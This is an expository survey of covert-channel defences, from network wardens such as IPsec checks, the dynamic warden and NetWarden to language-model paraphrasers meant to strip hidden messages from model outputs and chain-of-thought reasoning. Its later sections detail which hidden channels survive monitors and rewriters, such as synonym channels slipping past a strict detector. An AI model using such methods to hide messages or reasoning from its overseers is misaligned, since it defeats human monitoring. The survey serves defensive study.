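All of these rewrites work only if the receiver accepts an altered packet. IPsec, a set of security extensions for the Internet Protocol, can make the receiver reject it. Its authentication header contains an integrity check value, which the sender computes with a secret key from the parts of the packet that should stay the same or change only predictably in transit. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the packet if the result differs.

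A warden without the key can't compute a new authentication value to match its changes, so if it removes false addresses from a protected routing header, the receiver may discard the whole packet. Simmons's warden would have had the same difficulty with an authenticated letter. Lewandowski and colleagues left this problem out of their tests by assuming that the traffic didn't use IPsec.

The check leaves out the hop limit, because routers have to reduce it as they forward a packet, so a warden can still reset that field. Lucena and colleagues also leave the reserved bits of the fragment header off their list of channels that the check affects. But the check does protect the payload length and the field that identifies the next header, which several of the larger channels have to change.

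Integrity protection can help the warden when someone hides data in another sender's packets in transit. That change also makes the integrity check fail, unless an accomplice removes the hidden data before the packets arrive. The receiving system can record the failure, which may expose the tampering. A compromised machine that sends its own packets can avoid this problem by inserting the hidden data before it computes the integrity value, so that the value protects the hidden data too.

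Lewandowski and colleagues argued that a packet of this kind may not be legitimate traffic, in which case nothing is lost if the receiver discards it. That may be true of packets that exist only to carry a secret, but a compromised machine can also hide data in packets that its honest user needs. A warden that alters every protected packet would also cut off all the uncompromised machines that use IPsec.

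The warden's position can resolve the conflict. An IPsec tunnel wraps a whole packet inside another one for part of its journey. Lucena and colleagues explain that a warden in the middle of an authenticated tunnel can clean the outer packet's header, but risks breaking the communication if it changes the inner one. If the tunnel is also encrypted, the warden can't read the inner header. A warden placed before the tunnel begins or after it ends avoids both problems, but the organization that runs it has to control one of those points.

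*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) builds on the warden of Fisk and colleagues to propose a gateway for AI data centres, which would help enforce possible international agreements on AI. The gateway would normally be placed this way too, on the data centre's side of the point where encryption from the outside world ends. It sets padding to zero and replaces other free header fields with random values, which the data centre's operator and the inspector generate jointly so that neither can use them to signal. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule to limit timing channels.

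The gateway doesn't rewrite the AI models' text. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a centre with 200,000 processors at full capacity could still leak about 40 megabits per second through small variations in that text, even if inspectors could rerun the models to check their outputs. They estimate that all the other remaining channels together could leak far less.

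## Opponents who adapt and wardens that change their rules, 2012 to 2021

The address check of Lewandowski and colleagues was much weaker against senders who knew about it, and other fixed rules have the same problem. A sender who can learn a warden's rules will use a channel they don't cover. Suppose a warden blocks 47 out of 50 hidden channels. A sender who picks one at random and sticks to it has a 94 percent chance of failing. A sender who can tell what gets through will find an open channel after about 13 tries on average, and can then use it until the rules change.

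Mazurczyk and colleagues assume that some channel is always open, because network protocols offer more places to hide data than anyone has written rules for. In their experiments, a warden that kept 95 percent of its rules on all the time slowed a hidden transfer by only 1 percent compared with having no warden.

### Slowing down the switches

In 2012, Wendzel and Keller of the University of Hagen in Germany built a warden that slows a sender's switching between network protocols. A sender may switch in order to spread hidden data over several protocols so that none looks unusual, or to use the choice of protocol as the signal.

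In both cases, packets from different protocols have to arrive in the order the sender intended. The Hagen warden forwards a packet immediately if it uses the same protocol as the one before, and delays it if the protocol has changed. Later packets can then overtake the delayed one and scramble the hidden message, unless the sender waits for the delay to pass at every switch. Like the Pump, the warden is designed to limit a channel's rate, not to detect the channel.

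Wendzel and Keller estimated the highest rate at which a message could still arrive intact as

*B* = *b* / (*p* × *d* + *T*)

where *b* is the number of hidden bits per packet, *p* the chance that a packet changes protocol, *d* the warden's delay and *T* the normal transmission time. In their test network, *T* was 0.005 seconds, and a sender who used two protocols to send one bit per packet switched 47 percent of the time. The formula gives about 2 bits per second for a one-second delay and 1 bit per second for a delay of 2.1 seconds. The rates they measured were close to these. Without the delay, the formula gives 200 bits per second.

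The warden is less effective when each packet carries more bits. At ten bits per packet, with a switch every second packet on average, it would need a delay of about 20 seconds to limit the channel to 1 bit per second. Such packets may also have room for information about their order, which would let the receiver put them back in order. Wendzel and Keller acknowledged that their warden couldn't completely solve this problem.

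Honest users also switch protocols, as when a browser looks up a website's address with one protocol and fetches the page with another, so the warden delays their traffic too. It can avoid most of these delays by tracking each pair of machines separately, but many organizations have all their computers share one public address, and Wendzel and Keller had no full solution for that. In their test, a 10-megabyte download took 0.41 to 0.57 seconds without the warden and 0.43 to 3 seconds with it, with most of the delay at the start of the connection. A longer version of the work, *Preventing Protocol Switching Covert Channels* (2012), adds a list of permitted protocol sequences and proposes combining the warden with a detector.

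Administrators have to choose the delay. Wendzel and Keller suggested minimizing

*ε* × *R*(*d*) + (1 − *ε*) × *S*(*d*)

where *R* is the leakage, *S* the harm to legitimate users, and *ε* a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much the administrator cares about leakage. A longer delay reduces *R* but increases *S*. The formula doesn't tell a site which *ε* to choose, but it makes the trade-off explicit, whereas the US government's targets applied the same limits to every system.

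A sender who learns the exact delay can compensate for it, so Wendzel and Keller proposed choosing a random delay for each packet, for example between 0.1 and 2 seconds.

### Shuffling the rules

The dynamic warden of Mazurczyk and colleagues picks some of its rules at random, applies them for a few seconds, and then picks again, regardless of the previous selection or the traffic. The channels a sender has just found may therefore stop working.

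Security researchers call this approach moving target defence. According to *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (2019), it works by making an attacker's information out of date before she can use it, and the changes have to be random because she can eventually learn a fixed pattern.

Mazurczyk and colleagues tested their warden on a small network, placing it between a sender and a receiver. The pair could use 50 hidden channels in packet headers, and the warden had exactly one rule for each. The sender and receiver kept an updated list of the channels that seemed open and used only those. The researchers gave them generous help in learning which channels were open, to make the test close to a worst case for the warden.

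The main measure was how long the receiver took to collect 400 hidden packets. The fixed warden kept 95 percent of its rules on throughout. The dynamic warden had 20, 30 or 40 percent on at a time and reshuffled them at intervals of 1 to 35 seconds.

Every version of the dynamic warden slowed the transfer more than the fixed one. Keeping 40 percent of the rules on and reshuffling them every two seconds worked best, making the transfer take 25 percent longer than under the fixed warden. The sender also needed about 1,450 packets instead of 1,100, because more of her information about open channels was wrong.

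Frequent reshuffling took a lot of processor time. With 40 percent of the rules on and a new selection every second, the dynamic warden used almost four times as much as the fixed one. With 30 percent on and a four-second interval, the two used the same amount. The dynamic warden also needed about 25 percent more memory. As a compromise, Mazurczyk and colleagues recommended 40 percent of the rules and a ten-second interval, which took about as much processor time as the fixed warden. They give the slowdown at this setting as 20 percent in one place and 25 percent in another.

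Because ordinary traffic had fewer rules to pass through, a 100-megabyte download at the recommended setting finished about 7 percent sooner than under the fixed warden. The researchers didn't report how long the download took with no warden.

Even with the slowdown, a short secret could still get out quickly. Under the dynamic warden, the hidden transfers ran at about one packet per second. If each packet carried only one bit, a 128-bit key would get through in about 128 seconds, and the dynamic warden would account for only about 26 of those seconds. Mazurczyk and colleagues argued that the extra time and traffic give other defences a better chance of noticing the transfer. But the warden's value then depends on detection, which Fisk and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

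### Choosing rules from the traffic

Random shuffling wastes some of the warden's effort, because many active rules cover channels nobody is using at the time. In *Adaptive Warden Strategy for Countering Network Covert Storage Channels*, Chourib, Wendzel and Mazurczyk (2021) proposed choosing the rules based on the traffic the warden observes.

Chourib and colleagues reported that this worked better than changing the rules periodically. In 2019, Mazurczyk and colleagues had hoped that an adaptive warden could limit hidden channels as well as a dynamic one while checking each packet against fewer rules, which would make it faster.

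Choosing rules based on traffic also gives the sender some influence over the warden. The dynamic warden doesn't use traffic to select its rules, which its designers considered an advantage because the sender can't affect which rules come next. The adaptive warden lacks this protection because the traffic it monitors includes the sender's own packets.

### NetWarden

All of these wardens ran in software, where each additional rule takes processor time. *NetWarden* (Xing, Kang and Chen, 2020) moved most of the work to a programmable switch, a device that forwards packets between machines and can be programmed to inspect and change their headers along the way. The switch sits between a rack of servers with sensitive data and the rest of the network, and the design assumes that an attacker may control any of the servers.

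For simple header fields, NetWarden uses familiar methods, such as clearing reserved bits and replacing identification numbers with random ones. It also handles two fields whose values vary naturally during a TCP connection. One is the acknowledgement number, which shows how much data has arrived. A machine may acknowledge only part of what it has received, so a compromised server could signal by choosing how much to acknowledge. NetWarden holds back partial acknowledgements until it can send a full one. The other is the receive window, which shows how much more data a machine can accept. NetWarden rounds this number down so that fewer of its bits can vary.

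Xing and colleagues tested the prototype against four kinds of header channel:

| Hidden channel | Without NetWarden | With NetWarden |
|---|---|---|
| IP identification number | 16 bits per packet | Eliminated |
| TCP starting number | 32 bits per connection | Eliminated |
| Partial acknowledgements | 11 bits per packet | Eliminated |
| Receive window | 16 bits per packet | 2 bits per packet |

The last result is an eightfold reduction, but a sender could still transmit a 128-bit key by using 64 packets instead of 8. Ordinary machines need the receive window to report real changes in their free memory, so the warden can't replace it with a constant.

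#### Timing channels

Delaying packets disrupts signals in their timing, but doing this to every connection would slow down all the honest ones. NetWarden therefore delays packets only on connections that a detector flags:

1. The switch measures the gaps between packets and keeps an approximate count of short and long ones.
2. If a connection's pattern is clearly abnormal, the switch sends the exact gaps to a software program.
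3. The program uses a statistical test to compare them with gaps from traffic known to be innocent.
4. If they differ enough, NetWarden collects the connection's packets and releases them in bursts on a timer, which destroys the original gaps.

In a test where half the connections carried hidden messages, this procedure detected them about as accurately as running the full statistical test on every connection. When the sender changed the gaps by more than 400 microseconds, the defence reduced the share of hidden bits a receiver could read correctly from almost all to about half, which is no better than guessing.

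#### Hiding the delay

The delay could still harm honest users if the detector flagged them by mistake. TCP sends data in rounds and waits for acknowledgements before it continues, so a delay of Δ in each of *k* rounds makes a transfer *k* × Δ longer. NetWarden avoids most of this slowdown by acknowledging the data itself, after the time that a reply would normally take. The sender then starts each round on schedule, and the transfer finishes only about Δ late. With 20 rounds and a delay of 50 milliseconds, the extra time falls from 1,000 milliseconds to about 50. NetWarden keeps a copy of the data it has acknowledged in case the receiver doesn't get it.

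When NetWarden disrupted timing channels, transfers took 9.8 percent longer on average without this technique and 0.06 percent longer with it. The worst slowdown fell from 47.7 percent to 1.8 percent. A similar technique for the receive window reduced the average slowdown from 28.4 percent to 0.4 percent.

The switch carried 99.98 gigabits per second on a port with a maximum of 100, and delayed each packet by between 3 and 101 nanoseconds. The software could handle only 4.5 gigabits per second of traffic from suspicious connections before it began to lose packets, so an attacker might try to overload it. To prevent this, NetWarden cuts off connections that fill its memory without making progress. If too many connections look suspicious, it shuts down any further ones that the detector flags, which could include legitimate ones.

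NetWarden's timing defence also depends on its detector working outside the laboratory. In August 2026, Li and Song reported in *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts* that existing methods for detecting signals in packet size and timing were unreliable across different applications, and that some had high rates of false alarms. NetWarden reduces the harm a false alarm does to an honest user, but it leaves the timing of any channel its detector misses unchanged.

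### Rotating rules or keeping them all on

In the 2019 experiment, each of the 50 channels had one matching rule, so a warden with every rule on would have blocked them all, but Mazurczyk and colleagues did not report testing one. They gave processing time as the reason for not running every rule. They estimated that a fast link could deliver more than a million packets per second, which leaves one processor core about 3,000 instructions for each packet. If a rule takes 100 instructions, the core can apply only 30 rules.

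They accepted that additional cores could handle more packets, but objected that 30 rules would still delay each packet by a microsecond, and that a longer delay could affect internet phone calls. This objection is weak, because a round trip on a typical network path takes thousands of microseconds. NetWarden also shows that a switch can apply some rules to every packet with a delay of at most a tenth of a microsecond. However, its prototype covered only six types of channel, and a switch has limited memory and circuitry for rules, so a large enough set wouldn't fit.

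The cost also depends on where an organization puts its wardens. In *Optimization of Warden Network Functions for Mitigating Network Covert Channels*, Litzinger, Keller and Caviglione (2025) describe a way to calculate the cheapest arrangement of software wardens across a network. They tested it on artificial networks with realistic structures.

If a warden can't run every rule, it makes sense to keep changing which ones are off. Suppose a random share *s* of the rules is on at any time, and a sender stays on one channel without trying to learn anything. A fraction 1 − *s* of her packets will get through, so the transfer takes 1/(1 − *s*) times as long. With 40 percent of the rules on, it takes about 1.67 times as long. Mazurczyk and colleagues used this calculation to argue that a sender can't easily beat the dynamic warden by refusing to adapt, since the senders who did adapt lost only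 25 percent.

The same formula shows how much protection the dynamic warden loses by turning most of its rules off. With 95 percent of the rules on and the remaining 5 percent changing at random, the transfer would take 20 times as long. A sender who learned quickly would do better, but she would have only two or three open channels to find each time the rules changed. The fixed warden in the experiment did badly because the same few channels were always open, so its failure doesn't show that a warden should run fewer rules.

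Mazurczyk and colleagues also tested wardens that randomly varied both the number of active rules and the interval. Each result in the table is an average of 20 runs.

| Rules on at a time | Interval | Time for 400 hidden packets | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 1–35 seconds | 379 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 20–40% | 1–10 seconds | 379 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| 2–100% | 1–35 seconds | 400 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
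| 20–100% | 1–10 seconds | 416 seconds | 6.7 seconds |

In the first two rows, changing the rules more often used more processor time but didn't slow the transfer. Between the second and fourth rows, doubling the average share of active rules from 30 to 60 percent slowed it by about 10 percent. Shorter intervals did help in the earlier tests, where each setting stayed constant, but the results in this table suggest using a warden's spare processor time to run more rules rather than to change them more often.

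Rotating a warden's rules doesn't help at all against a channel that none of the rules cover. *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) describes a similar finding by Evans and colleagues, who studied programs that randomize their own layout to hinder attackers. Randomization could help against attackers who had to learn the layout first, if the layout changed quickly enough, but it gave no advantage against attackers who bypassed it.

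Much of what the sender has learned can also remain useful after the warden randomly selects new rules. If 20 of the 50 rules are on and the warden picks 20 again at random, each channel that was open has a 60 percent chance of staying open. *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (2014) simulated a related problem, in which a defender kept changing the platform that an attacker had to break into. The attacker began to succeed after about 40 rounds when the changes were random, but only after almost 60 when the defender chose platforms that differed from one another. The benefit of choosing differing platforms shrank in later rounds as the attacker built up more methods.

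Varying a defence helps only if the opponent's success depends on the part that varies. *Structural Limits of Soft Fusion in Multi-Warden Covert Communication* (Arghavani, Dey and Ahlén, 2026) studied wardens that listen for hidden radio transmissions and pool their measurements. Randomly varying the number of active wardens gave no meaningful advantage, because the best threshold for raising an alarm was the same however many were active. For text, *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) found no lasting advantage from randomized rewriting in a small pilot. Dimgba and Williams caution that the results for changing wardens come from network traffic.

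Turning rules off also lets through senders whom a fixed warden would have stopped. In the 2019 set-up, a sender who never adapted would almost always fail against the fixed warden, because 95 percent of the channels were permanently closed. Against the dynamic warden with 40 percent of its rules on, she would have a 60 percent chance of getting through in any given interval. If she repeated a short message over five intervals, all five attempts would fail with a probability of 0.4^5, or about 1 percent.

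A rule that does not harm honest users, such as setting padding to zero, should therefore stay on if the warden has the capacity. Rotation makes more sense for rules that interfere with legitimate functions, because each function would then work some of the time. But a network engineer whose traceroute fails for ten seconds and then works again may find the fault harder to diagnose than a permanent one.

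## Language models as rewriters, 2023 to 2026

A network warden needs a rule for each channel it closes, while a language model that rewords a whole text might close many channels at once, including some that nobody has listed. Researchers first discussed this idea because they worried about what models might hide in their written reasoning.

### Paraphrasing hidden reasoning

Language models often answer hard questions better if they first write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. The model reads its earlier steps as it writes later ones, so the text can carry information from one step to the next. Ray's *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2022) explained how some of that information could come to be hidden from people. The wording varies at random at first, but some variations will happen to coincide with information that helps in later steps. If developers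 then train the model on the reasoning texts that led to correct answers, those variations will become more common, even if the model has no intent to deceive.

In the comments on the post, one reader proposed training a second language model to rewrite the reasoning in a different format while keeping its meaning as close as possible, which would destroy any signal that depended on the exact words. Ray agreed this was a possible remedy, but thought it premature to work on remedies before anyone had demonstrated the problem.

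Another reader doubted that a signal would end up in the wording at all. Developers usually penalize a model during this kind of training for departing from its earlier habits, and the reader expected odd grammar to draw a larger penalty than a change of subject. If that is right, a faithful rewriter would preserve most of the signal, just as a reworded cigar order would still have contained the message about the cruisers.

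In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the exact wording of a model's reasoning carried useful information. They paraphrased the beginning of the reasoning and had the model continue from there. If the wording had carried such information, the model's answers should have become worse. Paraphrasing made little difference on mathematics and logic problems, so the models of the time were probably not hiding reasoning in their wording.

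Later that year, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) tested paraphrasing as a defence in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They had GPT-3.5 reword answers that contained hidden messages. Many of the answers were written by GPT-4, a stronger model. On average, no more than about 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text survived the rewording. At that rate, a 128-bit key would need about 43 kilobytes of text, or roughly 7,000 words.

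Roger and Greenblatt used a weaker model as the paraphraser because a model that can read a hidden message could also deliberately preserve it. An Alignment Forum post of the same title describes the general arrangement, which is the original form of the trusted rewriter. Trusted, less capable models paraphrase a powerful model's outputs before other copies of that model read them.

A weak rewriter is also limited in what it can remove. If an answer contains a large prime number for encryption, the rewriter may detect that the number could hold a message but be unable to produce another suitable one. In a computer program, it may be unable to tell whether two instructions can be safely swapped. Roger and Greenblatt suggested penalizing answers that are hard to paraphrase, such as those that don't take their prime numbers from a standard library. That would remove some of the sender's choices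 before the text reached the rewriter.

Paraphrasing had little effect on the quality of mathematical explanations but lowered scores on general requests by 8 percent. It added about 5 percent to the cost of using GPT-4 at October 2023 prices, and about 50 percent to the waiting time. Roger and Greenblatt warned that quality could suffer much more if the best models became far more capable than the best ones that anybody could trust as rewriters.

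### StegoGuard-LM

An effective rewriter may still protect very little if it receives only some of the messages. In 2026, Dimgba and Williams tested this with StegoGuard-LM, which combines a detector with a rewriter. They cite several network wardens as precedents, including NetWarden, the warden by Fisk and colleagues, and the dynamic and adaptive wardens. Their system is placed between a sender and a cooperating receiver and has access only to the user's prompt and the response.

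They built the test as follows:

1. Two models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, wrote 160 clean responses on ten topics, half conversational and half technical. Each model had about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, which is small by current standards.
2. The researchers tried to hide a message in each response through three channels. One used the model's choice of each successive word or word fragment, one used synonyms, and one used invisible formatting characters.
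3. They kept only the messages that the receiver could decode perfectly with no defence in place. This left 423 of 480, and most of the rest failed because the response had no suitable place for a synonym.
4. All three channels worked in 104 of the responses, which gave 104 matched sets of one clean text and three with hidden messages.
5. A still smaller model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, reworded every text. A separate program removed formatting characters.
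6. The researchers compared what the receiver could recover when they treated every text with what it could recover when they treated only those that a detector flagged.

Step 3 prevents the common error of crediting the warden with removing a hidden message that was already unreadable.

The detector combined 17 measurements, most of them based on how predictable the wording was to two other models. The researchers tested it on topics absent from its training data, at two settings. The strict setting targeted a false-alarm rate of 1 percent on clean responses, and the sensitive one allowed more false alarms so that it would miss fewer messages. Suspicious formatting characters were always removed, whatever the detector's result for the wording.

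The table gives each result out of 104. A message counts as stopped if the receiver could not recover it in full.

| | Every text treated | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-choice messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Formatting-character messages stopped | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Clean responses altered | 104 | 35 | 1 |

Rewriting every response stopped all but one of the 104 synonym messages. When the same rewriter ran only on responses that the strict detector flagged, it stopped just one, because the detector flagged only one. The detector also flagged one of the 104 clean responses, so at this setting it found synonym messages no better than chance. A better rewriter would not have helped, since the other 103 messages never reached it.

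The detector's average results hid this gap. Across the three channels, the strict setting stopped exactly half of the hidden messages. The detector also looked good on a standard measure, the chance that it rates a random text with a hidden message as more suspicious than a random clean one. That chance was 90 percent overall, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but it was 99 percent for word choice, 100 percent for formatting characters and only 73 percent for synonyms.

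The synonym channel was harder to detect partly because it carried so little. In one example, a response of 67 words and word fragments held 67 hidden bits in the word-choice version and 2 in the synonym version. Another word-choice response contained a misspelling and capital letters in the middle of words. A synonym message changes only a few words, so it leaves much less evidence.

The synonym messages were one to four bits long, so sending a 128-bit key would take 32 to 128 responses. If a sender needed 64, the strict detector would have about a 46 percent chance of flagging at least one, assuming each response has the same independent risk. But someone who sent 64 innocent responses would face the same chance, so a flag would not help tell the two senders apart.

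#### Paying for a more sensitive detector

The sensitive setting stopped 72 synonym messages but also altered 35 clean responses. Rewriting a random third of all traffic would have altered about as many clean responses and stopped only about a third of the messages, about half as many as the detector did. Even with the detector, almost a third of the synonym messages got through intact.

The test also contained far more hidden messages than ordinary traffic would, with three-quarters of the texts carrying one. If only one response in a thousand carried a synonym message, using the sensitive detector would mean rewriting about 340 clean responses for every thousand sent, and only about one rewrite in 490 would stop a message. Rewriting only flagged responses at this setting would still affect fewer honest users than rewriting every response.

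Removing formatting characters worked on every message hidden in those characters and on none of the others. Like a normalizer's rule for padding, the rule specifies exactly what to remove, so the program doesn't have to interpret the text. It can still do some harm, since Persian spelling, for example, uses an invisible character to keep certain letters apart. Dimgba and Williams recommend testing it on legitimate formatting and multilingual text before deployment.

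#### Survival in part

Part of a hidden message may survive rewriting even if the receiver can't recover the whole message. The word-choice decoder still returned some bits after rewriting, but only about half of those it could compare were correct, which is what guessing would produce. A different decoder might have done better. Dimgba and Williams point to research on watermarks, which are statistical patterns that developers put in a model's text to identify it later. Some remain detectable after paraphrasing if the text is long enough. Detecting a watermark isn't the same as recovering a secret, because a watermark has to convey only that it is present, but its survival shows that a paraphrase can weaken a pattern without erasing it.

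### Varying the rewrite and switching channels

The dynamic warden of Mazurczyk and colleagues had slowed hidden transfers by changing its rules at random. Dimgba and Williams tried randomness in text by having the rewriter produce three versions of each response, choosing its wording partly by chance. Synonym messages survived 10 of these 312 rewrites, or about 3 percent, compared with 1 of 104 when the rewriter always gave the same output for the same input. No complete word-choice message survived under either method.

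StegoGuard-LM randomly varied only the new wording of responses that the detector had already flagged, whereas the network warden randomly changed which channels were open. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether randomly changing what gets rewritten would help.

The researchers then tested senders who respond to failure, running four rounds on 48 of the responses with the sensitive detector setting. One sender repeated the same attempt. Another tried a different version within the same channel after each failure, and a third switched between the word-choice and synonym channels.

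All three senders delivered 10 bits in the first round, counting only complete messages. By the last round, the sender who repeated the same attempt still delivered 10, and the one who stayed within a channel delivered 12. The sender who switched channels delivered 19 against the predictable rewriter and 20 against the randomized one. Every successful message used synonyms, so switching helped mainly by moving senders out of the word-choice channel, where they always failed.

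These gains came from few responses. Switching did better than repeating the first attempt for six of the 48 responses against the predictable rewriter and seven against the randomized one, and made no difference for the rest. The researchers made 27 comparisons for each measure of success, enough for some to look significant by chance. After correcting for this, they found no statistically significant differences between senders or between the two kinds of rewriting.

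The set-up also limited what a sender could gain. Of the 48 responses, 28 had only one workable synonym version, so a sender who stayed in that channel had nothing else to try. Senders chose methods from a fixed list and could not invent new ones. Dimgba and Williams cite earlier work in which models that learned under paraphrasing sometimes kept communicating secretly, so their own figures are not an upper limit on what a more capable sender could do. The detector had an unfair advantage in these rounds because it had trained on many of the same responses.

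### What happens to an honest answer

In the four-round test, the defence rewrote 16 of the 48 clean responses. Dimgba and Williams measured the damage by having a model score how similar each delivered response was to the original, with 1 for identical texts. The average was 0.987, but that included the 32 unchanged responses. With the predictable rewriter, the 16 rewritten responses averaged 0.960, and the lowest score was 0.924.

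Such a score can miss changes that matter to a reader. In one recorded example, a response advising graduate students on time management carried a one-bit message and differed from the clean version by a single word. Unlike the wartime censor, who changed one word and kept the news, the rewriter changed the advice when it removed the message. It added advice to take breaks, left out the advice to balance work with personal life, and no longer mentioned graduate students.

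An honest user would probably have received a rewritten answer too, because nine of the ten versions of the detector also flagged the clean original. Changes like these do little harm in general advice about time management. They could do much more harm in a medical dose, a contract or a program, even when similarity is high. Dimgba and Williams used no human judges, and the same model wrote and scored the rewrites. They also didn't measure how much time or computing power the defence would need in service.

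A larger rewriter might preserve the content better, but the test offers no evidence either way. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) tested two paraphrasers on six hidden channels and concluded that paraphrasing can't reliably remove every type of hidden content.

### Rules before models

If some hidden channels can be closed without changing a message's meaning, a warden can close those for everyone and save riskier rewriting for later. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a defence based on this distinction. It monitors the outgoing messages of AI agents, which are models that use tools and act on a user's behalf. Metere works for Enclawed, the company behind the design, and tested it against purpose-built hidden channels.

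The first stage always runs. It strips invisible characters, replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets with ordinary ones, and puts the fields of structured data in a fixed order. Metere calls these changes lossless because they shouldn't alter anything a human reader sees. The stages that standardize spacing, punctuation and wording are lossy, so by default they only record what they would have changed. An administrator can switch them on after seeing how they would affect normal traffic.

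The default setting reduced the average capacity of the tested text channels by 60.2 percent, and turning on every stage eliminated it. Results under the default again varied widely by channel. Channels that relied on invisible characters or field order closed completely, while the synonym channel lost no capacity. The monitor flagged every synonym message but delivered it unchanged, so the default acted as a passive warden for that channel.

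To close the synonym channel, Metere uses fixed rules that replace each group of synonyms with one standard choice. The rules also standardize contractions and the choice between active and passive sentences. This gives parts of English a canonical form. A second pass changes nothing, which is the same check Handley and colleagues applied to their normalizer. In 40 trials per channel, the receiver did no better than guessing. But the rules cover only the alternatives on their lists, a limitation Anderson's software pirate also had.

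The design also includes an optional step in which a language model rephrases the whole message. Metere left it out of the benchmark because its output varies and it needs a live model, but argues that it must be stronger than the fixed rules because it replaces all of the sender's wording. Dimgba and Williams's results count against that argument. Their rewriter sometimes reproduced the word that carried the hidden message, whereas a fixed rule replaces a listed synonym every time. A model may still catch alternatives that no list contains.

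Metere has a site run at most one of the two methods. Because they have different weaknesses, it might be better to run both, applying the fixed rules to the model's output. The rules would remove any listed synonym that the model had kept, but changing the text twice could lose more of its meaning. Nobody has tested that combination in this design.

The rephrasing model might also follow instructions contained in the text it receives instead of rewording them. Metere uses a fixed prompt to instruct the model to treat its input only as data, but accepts that a sufficiently capable attack could still succeed. If the model is unavailable, the original message goes out unchanged, even though most of the monitor fails closed. A site that relied on rewriting would therefore lose that protection during an outage.

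Rewording also doesn't change when a message is sent. Metere found that rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the tested timing channel open, while releasing messages on a fixed schedule closed it. The schedule is off by default because it delays every message. Even with every stage running, an agent can leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. The monitor therefore also sets a limit on suspected hidden bits for each destination, and can delay or block messages once that limit is reached.

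### The rewriter's own choices

A rewriter replaces the sender's word choices with its own, and those can carry information too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed one model to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase text, and trained a second model on the paraphrases. The second model's preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points.

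The researchers filtered the paraphrases aggressively to make sure they kept the original meaning, but the preference still transferred, even when the text contradicted it. An overseer who checked only whether each paraphrase was faithful would have found nothing wrong.

This effect, called subliminal learning, requires a model to train on the text, so it doesn't show that a human reader or an ordinary receiver would pick anything up. If developers use rewritten outputs as training data, a rewriter could remove one model's hidden signal and unintentionally add its own. Choosing a weak model, as Roger and Greenblatt proposed, reduces the risk that the rewriter will understand and preserve a secret, but the weak model may still have unwanted traits to pass on.

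Paraphrasing has also given mixed results as a remedy for subliminal learning. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared it with other defences and found that, even with paraphrasing, the trained model still acquired the unwanted trait in many configurations. But the experiment paraphrased the prompts in the training data, whereas a warden would reword the responses, so the result doesn't show how well unconditional rewriting of outputs would work.

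## Testing whether a rewrite removed hidden content, 2025 to 2026

Dimgba and Williams could count the messages that survived StegoGuard-LM because they had hidden the messages themselves and had the programs to decode them. An overseer usually knows neither what was hidden nor how to decode it, so he can see that a rewritten text reads normally, but not whether the original contained anything hidden or whether the rewrite removed it.

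### No sample of innocent text

Cachin and Hopper and colleagues both define hidden messages in ways that depend on knowing what innocent messages look like. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues explain why this requirement is circular for a model's written reasoning. To collect innocent examples, the overseer would first have to filter out reasoning that hides something, but he needs the examples to do that. Examples from another model may not help, because ordinary reasoning varies a lot with the model and its training.

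Researchers have instead asked other models whether a piece of reasoning looks suspicious or illegible. These models can flag harmless text or miss a hidden message. Training sometimes leaves a model with odd but harmless habits, and Anwar and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's o3 model in which nobody can tell whether the strange wording is a habit or a code. A well-hidden message may look entirely normal. Some methods produce text with exactly the same statistics as innocent text, so even comparing it with a perfect sample of innocent text wouldn't reveal the message.

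Two newer approaches measure what a model can do with a text instead of how the text looks.

### Retraining on paraphrases

Roger, who had tested paraphrasing with Greenblatt in 2023, looked for hidden reasoning in a model from the AI company Anthropic in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025). The test worked as follows:

1. Roger took 10,000 pieces of correct mathematical reasoning from an early version of the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
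2. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased them.
3. Roger trained two copies of the base model, the version from before Claude learned to reason this way. One copy learned to imitate the original reasoning and the other the paraphrases.
4. He compared the two copies' accuracy on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems.

The two copies did almost equally well. If the model had relied on information hidden in its wording, the copy that learned from paraphrases should have done worse. Models that learned to answer with no reasoning, or to count to 3,000 before answering, did poorly. The reasoning was therefore necessary and did more than give the model extra time to compute.

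A more direct test would be to paraphrase each paragraph as the model writes it, before the model can use anything hidden there. Roger tried this briefly, but asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy by 7 percent, even without any paraphrasing.

Anthropic has since repeated the retraining test on stronger models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a run with 11,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning and a newer paraphraser that copied fewer long passages. The run for Claude Mythos Preview used 9,000 pieces. The two copies performed very similarly in both cases, and Anthropic concluded that people could probably understand most of the information these models used in mathematics. It added that a model with no hidden code may still leave out things an overseer needs to know.

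Later models may be harder to read for other reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports denser reasoning with more jargon. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports that the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Neither document has a separate section on the retraining test.

#### Why the result is hard to interpret

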